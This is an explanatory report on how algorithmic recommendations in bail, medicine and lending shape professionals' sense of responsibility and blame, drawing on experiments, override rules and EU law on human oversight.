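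The interviews are only weak evidence that officials don't expect COMPAS to protect them from blame. Hartmann and Wenzelburger chose not to ask about blame directly because the subject is sensitive, and they acknowledge that interviewees may have preferred not to mention it. Most interviewees had also helped decide whether and how to introduce such tools, so they had some reason to describe COMPAS as a source of knowledge rather than an excuse. Judges and pretrial officers elsewhere have spoken more openly about using scores and overrides to deal with criticism.

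The paper suggests in its introduction that the chance to deflect blame "seems to affect" decisions, but it reports no clear evidence of this in its results section. The results section is more convincing, since officials who trust a score would behave the same way as officials who use it to deflect blame.

### When expected and actual protection differ

Judges may therefore be acting on a mistaken belief about how much the public will blame them. The judge in the earlier example thinks that the recommendation has reduced her loss after a visible mistake from 5 to 4. She grants lenient bail to a defendant with a 12 percent chance of misconduct because she expects a loss of 0.48, compared with 0.5 for money bail. If the public would blame her as much as it would have without the recommendation, her expected loss is actually 0.6. She has taken a bigger risk with her reputation than she realised,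 although she has done what the legislature wanted.

The opposite mistake is harder to discover. Suppose a judge detains a high-scoring defendant because she expects outrage if she overrides the score and he commits a crime. If voters would not have blamed her any more for ignoring the score, she has kept him in jail out of needless fear. She will never find out, because detaining him prevents the situation that would test her belief.

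Experience may not correct judges who are too optimistic about avoiding blame. The defendants a judge releases rarely commit crimes that make the news, and the cases she reads about are the ones that caused the most anger. Surveys may also be a poor guide to the criticism she would face, because respondents read a neutral story, whereas voters might see a campaign advert claiming that she ignored a warning. Her critics may also include prosecutors and victims' families, who know the case much better than most voters.

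No study here measures expected protection, decisions and actual blame together. A state that was about to introduce a bail recommendation could do so in three stages:

1. Before the change, judges read short cases and estimate how much criticism they would face if they released the defendant and he was rearrested. Half of the cases include a recommendation to release. The judges also rate how answerable they would feel.
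2. The state introduces the recommendation in randomly chosen counties first, and researchers compare bail decisions there with decisions in the other counties.
3. Voters read the same cases and rate how much they would blame the judge. Researchers also collect news reports, complaints and campaign adverts about real rearrests.

If protection from blame explains the extra leniency, judges who expected the most protection should change their decisions the most. If judges who expected none change theirs just as much, respect for the legislature or convenience is a better explanation. The voters' ratings and the news reports would show whether the judges who expected protection were right.

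Judges about to retire would be a useful comparison because they no longer face elections but can still feel responsible for their decisions. If they also became more lenient when given a recommendation and said they would feel less answerable for a rearrest, the recommendation would probably have reduced judges' sense of responsibility and not just their fear of voters.

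## Mandates, override rules and written assignments of responsibility

Every institution that introduces algorithmic recommendations has to decide whether staff must consult them, when staff must explain their decisions, who approves an override and who is responsible for the result. Kentucky accepts a two-word reason from judges who override a recommendation, while Allegheny County leaves overrides to a supervisor. A randomised trial has tested different statements about who is responsible. The other rules' likely effects on felt responsibility have to be inferred from what professionals say and do under them.

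### Compulsory or optional consultation

Staff who are required to look at a score still make the decision themselves, so the rule shouldn't make them feel much less responsible. But a worker can no longer say she never saw the warning. If consulting the score is optional, she may have to defend choosing not to look. An Eau Claire lawyer who brings a plea agreement without a COMPAS assessment is already in that position.

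The people who must use a system rarely chose it. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) discusses earlier research on courts and web newsrooms in which managers praised new algorithms while employees avoided them as far as possible. Requiring staff to consult an algorithm in such a workplace may produce little more than a log entry. The warning signs are that staff open scores for only a second or two, or only after recording their decision.

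Letting staff choose whether to consult a score can go wrong if they open it only when they want support for a decision they have already made. But the Colorado child welfare teams usually looked at the score even though they didn't have to, so institutions shouldn't assume that people will ignore an optional score.

Requiring staff to follow the system is much more drastic, because it takes the decision away from them. The German loan consultants responded to this partly by changing the data, so an institution with such a rule should check for entries that staff edit after a refusal.

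### Reasons for overrides, or for every decision

Asking staff for reasons only when they override a recommendation makes following it the easier choice, and may make overrides feel more like personal decisions. *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, a survey in Wales, found that patients and clinicians wanted clinicians to be free to reject AI recommendations, but it also found worries that clinicians would reject them without good reason. Requiring a written explanation addresses that worry but can also discourage good overrides.

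A fall in overrides is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose that staff override 100 recommendations a month and are right 40 times. After the institution introduces a form, they override 30 and are right 15 times. Their success rate has risen from 40 to 50 percent and they make 45 fewer mistaken overrides, but they also make 25 fewer correct ones. The form is an improvement if following bad advice and rejecting good advice do equal harm, but it makes things slightly worse if following bad advice does twice as much harm.

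Requiring a reason for every decision makes staff explain agreement as well as disagreement. It also takes more time, and because most decisions probably follow the recommendation, "agree with AI" could soon become the standard entry. Requiring reasons only in a random sample of cases, whichever way the decision went, would take less time.

Stock justifications are easy to detect. A reviewer can remove the names from ten explanations and try to match each one to its case. If she can't, the explanations contain nothing specific to the cases, and staff are probably writing them just to complete the form.

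### Supervisor approval

When an override needs a supervisor's approval, the supervisor shares the decision. The worker may find this reassuring, or she may stop thinking of the decision as hers. If only overrides need approval, the only decision she can make on her own authority is to follow the recommendation.

When staff need a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation, the approval rate may not show whether this requirement discourages overrides. A supervisor who approves 98 percent of requests could be lenient, or her staff could have learned to ask only when they are certain. Comparing the number of requests between supervisors, and between busy and quiet shifts, is more informative. If the cases are similar but staff stop making requests at night, they are probably following recommendations because nobody is available to approve an override.

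An institution could instead let staff override recommendations immediately and have a supervisor review a sample of decisions later. The sample should include decisions that followed the recommendation, or staff will learn that supervisors review only overrides.

### Liu and Wu's trial

Liu and Wu tested how physicians respond to different statements about who is responsible. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians on a Chinese online platform to four groups. They excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group.

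The ten cases came from China's medical licensing exam, and half were difficult. For each case, a physician made a diagnosis, rated her confidence, and then saw a diagnosis and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. She could revise her diagnosis if it differed from the model's, and otherwise went on to the next case.

| What the physicians read | Final accuracy | Difference from control (95% interval) | Calibration error |
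|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility (control) | 0.592 | – | 0.150 |
| The clinician is fully responsible | 0.596 | +0.004 (−0.089 to +0.098) | 0.193 |
| The clinician and the AI share responsibility equally | 0.496 | −0.096 (−0.199 to +0.007) | 0.383 |
| A prompt when the clinician and the AI disagree | 0.717 | +0.125 (+0.043 to +0.207) | 0.040 |

Physicians who got the prompts correctly diagnosed about one more case in ten than the control group. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Those who read that responsibility was shared equally got about one fewer case right than the control group, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

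The last column measures how well confidence matched accuracy, and lower is better. Liu and Wu define it as the absolute difference between a physician's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether she was right (1) or wrong (0). By that definition, 0.040 looks implausibly low. The prompted physicians got 28 percent of their diagnoses wrong, so even if they were fully confident in every correct answer, their average confidence in the wrong ones would have to be below 2 on the 7-point scale. The figures make more sense as average confidence minus average accuracy. If so, the equal-sharing group was overconfident by about 38 percentage points and the prompted group by about 4.

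Liu and Wu's trial doesn't show that institutions should assign responsibility "dynamically", their term for the arrangement with prompts, because it can't separate the assignment of responsibility from the other things in the prompt. The prompt told physicians to take responsibility for the final decision, which is much the same as what the "fully responsible" physicians read. But it also told them to check the information, and the protocol says they saw the AI's confidence level as well. The paper nevertheless describes the responsibility structure as the only difference between the groups.

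Even the role of timing is unclear. Liu and Wu contrast prompts at the moment of disagreement with statements read beforehand, but according to their methods section, the system showed group-specific messages during each case, before physicians submitted or revised a diagnosis. The instruction to check could explain the result by itself. That would fit the recruitment experiment in *Check the box!*, where people checked more after a warning about errors but not after a message about responsibility.

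A lower sense of ownership didn't reliably go with worse decisions. The equal-sharing and prompted groups both changed their diagnoses more often than the other two groups and gave themselves less of the credit. All four groups' first diagnoses were about equally good, but the equal-sharing group ended up the least accurate and the prompted group the most accurate. Physicians who were sharing responsibility may have accepted more of the AI's mistakes, but Liu and Wu don't say how often GPT-5.2 was right.

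It is also unclear with whom the equal-sharing physicians thought they were sharing responsibility. The protocol mentions the clinician and the AI system, while the paper describes a statement about clinicians and the developers of the algorithm. The difference matters because a developer, unlike software, could pay half of a claim.

Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt, and they acknowledge that diffusion of responsibility is only a plausible explanation for the equal-sharing group's poor calibration. The trial was small and open-label, so the physicians knew which arrangement they were under, and no patient or lawsuit depended on their answers. Liu and Wu also warn that people may start ignoring the prompts over time.

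The trial gives a hospital drafting a policy no reason to expect that stating the clinician is fully responsible will improve diagnoses, but some reason to avoid vaguely promising that responsibility will be shared equally. If the hospital makes such a promise anyway, the risk to monitor is that clinicians become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Responsibility without authority

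A policy can name a clinician as responsible for problems she has no power to fix. Adensamer and colleagues object, arguing that "responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making". On their view, if an employer requires an employee to use a discriminatory algorithm but doesn't enable her to understand or question it, the employer can't hold her accountable for it.

That seems right for a fault that appears only across thousands of cases. It is less convincing for an employee who notices that one recommendation is unfair and is free to reject it, because she can prevent that decision even though she can't repair the algorithm.

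Adensamer and colleagues also describe a "responsibility vacuum", in which so many managers, developers, auditors and users are involved that nobody knows who is responsible for a particular decision. They worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour to develop VerA, a digital tool for finding such problems before an organisation introduces a system. Users list everyone involved, then enter who does each task, who has to answer for each kind of problem and who has the authority to change things. VerA then flags any mismatches.

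A hospital that buys software for detecting brain bleeds might find the following.

| Problem | Who has to answer for it | Who can fix it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist misses a bleed | Radiologist | Radiologist | No mismatch |
| The software raises too many false alarms | Radiologist | Vendor, which sets the cut-off | Responsibility without authority |
| The software becomes less accurate | Nobody | Hospital and vendor | Responsibility vacuum |

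The hospital could deal with the false alarms by authorizing a named manager to change the cut-off or switch off the software, and by giving radiologists a way to report problems to that manager. But it has to assign somebody to look for the loss of accuracy.

The pandemic prevented Adensamer and colleagues from testing their guidelines and VerA in case studies as planned, so they discussed them with academics and representatives of workers and industry instead. It is still uncertain whether mapping responsibility changes what happens at work. A map also shows only who is supposed to answer for a problem, not who feels responsible for it. The radiologist may still feel responsible for the false alarms after the manager takes over, and the manager may never feel responsible.

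### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will settle some of these choices by law for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, the European Commission's official text on human oversight, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output "in any particular situation", and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

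Other duties apply to the organisation that uses the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the requirement to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An overseer who needs a supervisor's approval for every override arguably lacks that authority, though the supervisor may have it. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, though being informed does not in itself give them a say in it.

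None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and the administration of justice.
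- **2 August 2028** for AI in products such as medical devices.

The Act will generally apply to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. A hospital could therefore keep using an older imaging tool for years without being subject to these duties. A separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

The same regulation weakened a broader duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that people overseeing high-risk systems must still be competent.

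The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person explicitly consents, and the person can then ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an officer approve whatever the score indicates.

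These laws require a person with the power to intervene, but they can't make her feel responsible. She may treat oversight as paperwork, or worry about a fine without regarding the decision as hers. Consistent with this, neither imposing accountability on pilots nor telling physicians they were fully responsible clearly improved their performance.

Being aware of automation bias also differs from feeling responsible for a decision. A recruiter with 200 applications to process by Friday can know that people trust rankings too much and still follow the ranking. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

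The duties could still help indirectly, because training and real authority give an overseer more knowledge and control, which are good grounds for feeling responsible. An institution that names an overseer without giving her training or real authority does little more than expose her to blame.

### Whether a clinician's signature protects the hospital

Hospitals may have their own interest in putting a clinician's name on AI-assisted decisions. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, which Cambridge Judge Business School summarises in *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*. In the first, people held the hospital more responsible for harm to a patient, and were more likely to pursue legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was.

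The second study compared three ways of combining a doctor with AI. In one, the AI did the main task with limited oversight from the doctor. In another, the AI produced a result that the doctor reviewed or built on. In the third, the doctor worked closely with the AI while making an independent assessment. People held the hospital significantly less responsible, and were less inclined to complain, in the third arrangement.

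A doctor's involvement may therefore protect a hospital, but the studies don't show that her signature alone does. A doctor who signs AI reports without examining the images resembles the version with limited oversight. The result also fits the malpractice experiment, in which mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. In both studies, the protection seems to come from the doctor's own work on the case.

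Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. This is reasonable advice if the process really is collaborative, but a hospital that only claims it is could face a worse reaction if a patient's lawyer asks how long the doctor looked at the scan.

The Cambridge summary reports responsibility ratings for the hospital but not for the doctor, so it doesn't show whether her involvement reduced the total blame or moved some of it from the hospital to her. If it moved blame to her, the hospital gained at her expense, which is what critics of moral crumple zones fear. Even then, the hospital may gain little financially, since it would usually pay the claim anyway.

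In *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, an international survey, 92.3 percent of patients said that the endoscopist should remain responsible for decisions. The hospital may also bear responsibility. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 86 percent of junior doctors said that the clinician, alone or with others, would be responsible after an adverse event involving AI, and 41 percent named the hospital or health district. The sample was very small, as the percentages are consistent with 29 respondents.

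When no clinician takes part in the decision, the hospital could put its own name on the report, which many patients might find natural. In *How I would like AI used for my imaging*, a survey of children and young people, 113 of 171 respondents agreed that the hospital should be responsible for errors if AI worked autonomously, although most didn't want AI to work that way.

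## How presentation, timing and explanation change ownership

An institution can also change how responsible its staff feel without writing a rule, by choosing what the screen shows, when the advice appears and how it is worded. Researchers have tested several of these choices on professionals, but mostly measured accuracy or agreement with the AI. Most experiments that measured ownership or felt responsibility used lay people.

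### A score or a recommended action

Adding a flag to a score can change professionals' decisions even when the score hardly changes. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI tool estimated the likelihood of each finding, and a red triangle appeared beside any rated at 60 percent or more. Radiologists who saw these results from the start reported 20 percent of the findings that the AI had rated at 55 to 59 percent, but 48 percent of those it had rated at 60 to 65 percent. The triangle probably accounts for most of that difference, since the likelihoods were only a few points apart. Kentucky's judges reacted similarly to the recommendation attached to their bail score.

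In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians to read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and decide whether to send medical help or call the police. Some saw an AI message telling them to call the police, while others saw only a flag for risk of violence. The researchers also built a biased version of the AI, which suggested calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The table shows how much the AI's suggestion multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police.

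| AI system | Instruction to call the police | Flag for risk of violence |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Biased | 2.82 | 0.87 (no clear effect) |

Clinicians followed the instruction about equally closely whether or not the AI was biased, but they didn't follow the flag when the AI was biased. The flag therefore made it easier for them to reject bad advice, but it also weakened the influence of good advice. The AI had already applied a cut-off in both versions, so neither was just a score.

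None of these results shows how much the clinicians felt the decision was theirs. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) gives a philosophical reason to expect a difference. It argues that a decision belongs to someone when it reflects that person's own value judgments. Its example is Susan, a recruiter whose software ranks candidates using weights she doesn't fully understand. If she follows the ranking, her choice partly reflects values she has never endorsed, and happening to share those values isn't enough to make the decision hers.

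The cut-off for flagging a bleed on a head scan also involves a value judgment about how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more bleed. Showing the radiologist a probability leaves that judgment to her. But Zeiser thinks even purely descriptive information can weaken ownership, so showing a probability would not completely solve the problem.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI information with and without a recommendation. Thirty-five doctors and other providers had limited time to decide whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. When the screen showed both a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI. Direct comparisons found no clear difference between the summary alone and no AI, or between the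 summary alone and the summary with a recommendation.

The recommendation probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because it appeared only at the end of each case. In a third of the decisions that should have included one, participants moved on before it appeared. Answers they settled on before seeing the recommendation were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent in the version with only a summary.

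Participants' comments are more relevant to ownership than the accuracy figures are. Some worried that ignoring a recommendation could make colleagues distrust them or lead to legal trouble, and they had fewer concerns about the summary. One surgical resident said they "may be more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. A recommendation may therefore improve decisions while making it harder for junior doctors to act on their own view.

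### Advice before or after one's own judgment

People seem to feel more ownership if they do some of the work before seeing what the AI suggests. In *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people recruited online listed arguments for a health claim. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the rest first had to write at least three ideas alone. Those who began alone rated their ownership of the text at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for the others, and gave themselves more credit for it.

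The ownership scale included "I am accountable for all aspects of the text", so it mixed ownership with felt responsibility. The people who began alone probably also wrote more of the text themselves, so a radiologist who records a first reading and then adopts the software's instead might not feel the same ownership. The German hiring experiment found no clear effect of timing on felt responsibility, so ownership might rise without an increase in felt responsibility.

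Fogliato and colleagues studied how the timing of AI results affected radiologists' readings, but didn't measure ownership. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results together with the X-ray, while eight had to record a provisional reading first. The second group agreed with the AI on slightly fewer findings (89 percent compared with 91) and revised only 70 of 10,560 readings, including about 5 percent of those that conflicted with the AI.

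They may have felt committed to their own readings or just regarded the case as finished. They found the AI useful for 17 percent of the images, compared with 36 percent in the other group, although that difference could be due to chance.

Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups because two opposite effects roughly cancelled out. The table covers the findings that radiologists were least likely to disagree on, where the correct answer was most certain.

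| Accuracy of radiologists' readings | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Reading the case before seeing the AI's advice gave some protection against its mistakes but also made its correct advice less useful. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports the same protection among trainee teachers and notes that people who commit to an answer first may also resist good advice.

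Timing also affected how often the veterinary radiologists wanted help. When they saw something the AI hadn't flagged, those who had seen its results at once would have asked a colleague in 11 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for those who had read the images first. Reading first may make people surer of themselves and less inclined to share a difficult decision, but the groups were small and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

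Physicians were more willing to revise their answers in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's answer first, 82 percent when they gave their own first, and 75 percent using conventional resources. The 3-point gap between the two AI groups could be chance, but the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

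When physicians answered first, the AI's second opinion was less independent than it appeared. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the physician went first, but only 3 percent when the AI went first. A physician could therefore mistake her own ideas, repeated by the AI, for confirmation, and might then feel strong ownership of a diagnosis that nobody had independently checked. Image software avoids this problem if it never receives the radiologist's reading.

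Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's output may also help with accountability. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's dislike of diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician did this. Similarly, mock jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist who read the scan twice.

### One option or several

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues is the clearest test of whether having fewer options makes people feel less responsible. Each of the 274 lay participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone getting into trouble, and had up to seven seconds each time to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always listed six actions, but the AI left one, two, four or all six available, depending on the participant, and greyed out the rest. The right action was always available in the first nine videos, but in the tenth the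 drone crashed whatever they did.

Only the people with a single option felt less responsible for that crash. They also reported less causal influence over it and less knowledge of why it happened, the two usual conditions for moral responsibility. Reducing the options from six to two did not clearly change how responsible participants felt.

This suggests that people feel less responsible once they lose a meaningful choice. Participants given two plausible actions could still choose between them, but those given one could only accept it or do nothing, which couldn't save the drone. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. The drop may be less sudden than it looks, though, because a small, gradual decline between six options and two could easily go undetected in groups of about 70 people.

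Performance also differed only for people restricted to one action, who chose correctly more often in the first nine videos and decided faster. The other three groups performed about equally well. The experiment therefore found no middle setting that improved accuracy without reducing felt responsibility.

People with several options felt more responsible for the last crash, even though none of the options could have prevented it. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on apparent choice rather than real influence. A designer could exploit this by adding options that have no effect, and Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

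It is less clear whether people with one action blamed the AI more. The paper's abstract says that ratings of the AI didn't change, but its results show a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups, without giving the direction.

There are good reasons to doubt that the threshold applies to doctors or judges. Unlike the lay participants, they have a professional duty to decide. They can also think of options that aren't on the screen, such as ordering another scan or calling a colleague. Even a single recommendation leaves them more than one possible action, because a radiologist who sees "bleed" can still report the scan as clear.

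The German loan consultants who couldn't overrule their software are a closer match, but a few remarks from one bank can't establish a threshold.

### With or without reasons

Explanations could make professionals feel more responsible by giving them the knowledge to judge the advice, or less responsible by giving them an excuse for following it. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned professionals to receive explanations or not and then asked how responsible they felt.

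*AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* comes closest to testing whether explanations change how responsible clinicians feel. In the study, 68 clinicians each rated one of three cases involving AI. They rated the AI's advice as less explainable in one case than in the other two, but their ratings of responsibility didn't clearly differ between cases. This is weak evidence that explanations make no difference, because responsibility ratings were high in every case and the sample was too small to detect anything but large effects.

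Simple explanations have so far done little to help doctors tell good advice from bad, though they should at least do that if reasons restore knowledge. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested 86 intensive care doctors and found that advice with a simple explanation influenced them no more than the advice alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

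Physicians may nevertheless feel that they understand more. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* cites a survey of 170 physicians in which those who found AI more explainable also reported better understanding and more trust. Mastrianni and colleagues cite research in which explanations made medical providers more confident in an AI system even when they thought the explanations were poor. A doctor in that position has gained a reason to give afterwards but not much ability to spot a mistake, and the excuse prediction depends on that combination.

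Many clinicians don't seem to think they need an explanation of an AI system's recommendation to be responsible for the decision. In *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study covering 24 countries, most intensive care staff cared more about evidence that an AI system works than about how it works. They expected responsibility to stay with the clinician as long as AI was just another tool.

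An experiment could separate the two predictions by having the software give wrong advice and varying the kind of reason shown with it. The reason would be either checkable, such as an outline of the suspected bleed on the scan, or uncheckable, such as a statement only that the scan resembles earlier cases of bleeding. The table shows how responsible a radiologist would feel under each prediction after following the wrong advice, compared with one who saw no reason.

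| Prediction | Checkable reason | Uncheckable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons restore knowledge | More responsible | About the same |
| Reasons supply an excuse | Less responsible | Less responsible |

Both predictions could be partly right. A radiologist might blame herself for not looking properly at an outlined area, but feel let down by the software if she had nothing to check.

### Certain or hedged wording

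Researchers don't seem to have tested whether professionals feel differently responsible when an algorithm labels a scan "possible bleed" rather than "bleed". Hedged wording should leave more of the judgment to the reader and so increase her sense of ownership. But she may suspect that the vendor is protecting itself, particularly if the same hedge appears on every scan.

An AI system can also signal uncertainty by giving no advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) proposes that this spares experts the effort of weighing another opinion, but doesn't reduce the effort for less expert users, who must still decide and also work out why the system gave no advice. The paper cites a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments found dealing with AI advice so demanding that they stopped using it. Radiologists who ignore the software may feel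 full ownership of their reports, but the hospital then gets no benefit from it.

The wording of advice can change people's opinion of it without changing their decisions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but the label did not affect their accuracy or their reliance on the advice. A hospital that changes "bleed" to "possible bleed" should therefore measure clinicians' sense of ownership separately from their errors.

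### Two screens for the same head scan

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two screens for its bleed-detection software. On the AI-first screen, the radiologist sees "Bleed detected" and an outline of the suspicious area as soon as she opens the scan. On the radiologist-first screen, she sees only the scan until she records "bleed", "no bleed" or "unsure". The software then shows its estimated probability of a bleed and the same outline, and she can keep or revise her reading. With either screen, she decides what to report.

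A screen that shows the AI's results from the start will probably be faster. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a review of studies on lung nodules, found that reporting took less time when radiologists saw the AI's results while reading and more time when they saw them afterwards. In the two studies that compared both methods, radiologists caught about 2 percentage points more of the nodules when they read the scan before seeing the AI's results. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide, also reports that reading with the AI's results visible is faster and only minimally less accurate. But in a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists took about 190 seconds per image on average with either method.

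| | AI-first screen | Radiologist-first screen | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Lower | Higher | Qin and colleagues, with lay writers |
| Speed | Probably faster | Probably slower | Lung studies, though Fogliato and colleagues found no difference |
| Errors when the software is wrong | More | Fewer | Fogliato and colleagues |
| Errors when the software is right | Fewer | More | Fogliato and colleagues |

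Which screen produces fewer errors overall depends on how often the software is right. In the veterinary study, showing the AI at once gained 2 points of accuracy when it was right and lost 4 when it was wrong. If p is the share of readings that the software gets right, the AI-first screen is more accurate when:

**2p > 4(1 − p)**

So p must be above two-thirds. Decent software easily meets that threshold across all scans, since most patients have no bleed. It may not meet it among flagged scans, many of which can be false alarms. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the differences behind it were small and uncertain, and because it treats a missed bleed as no worse than a false alarm.

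The two screens also differ in wording and in whether they show a probability, so comparing them couldn't show that timing caused any difference. To find the cause, a hospital should first change only the timing. It could later add a prompt for cases of disagreement, like the one in Liu and Wu's trial.

The radiologist-first screen may not work as intended. If the software moves flagged scans to the top of the worklist, the radiologist can guess its result before she opens the image. The hospital may still want that order because a patient with a bleed can't wait, but it makes her first reading less independent. She could also click "unsure" on every scan to see the software's answer sooner, making the screen a slower version of the AI-first one. The hospital can detect this by checking how often each radiologist clicks "unsure" and how long she looks at the scan first.
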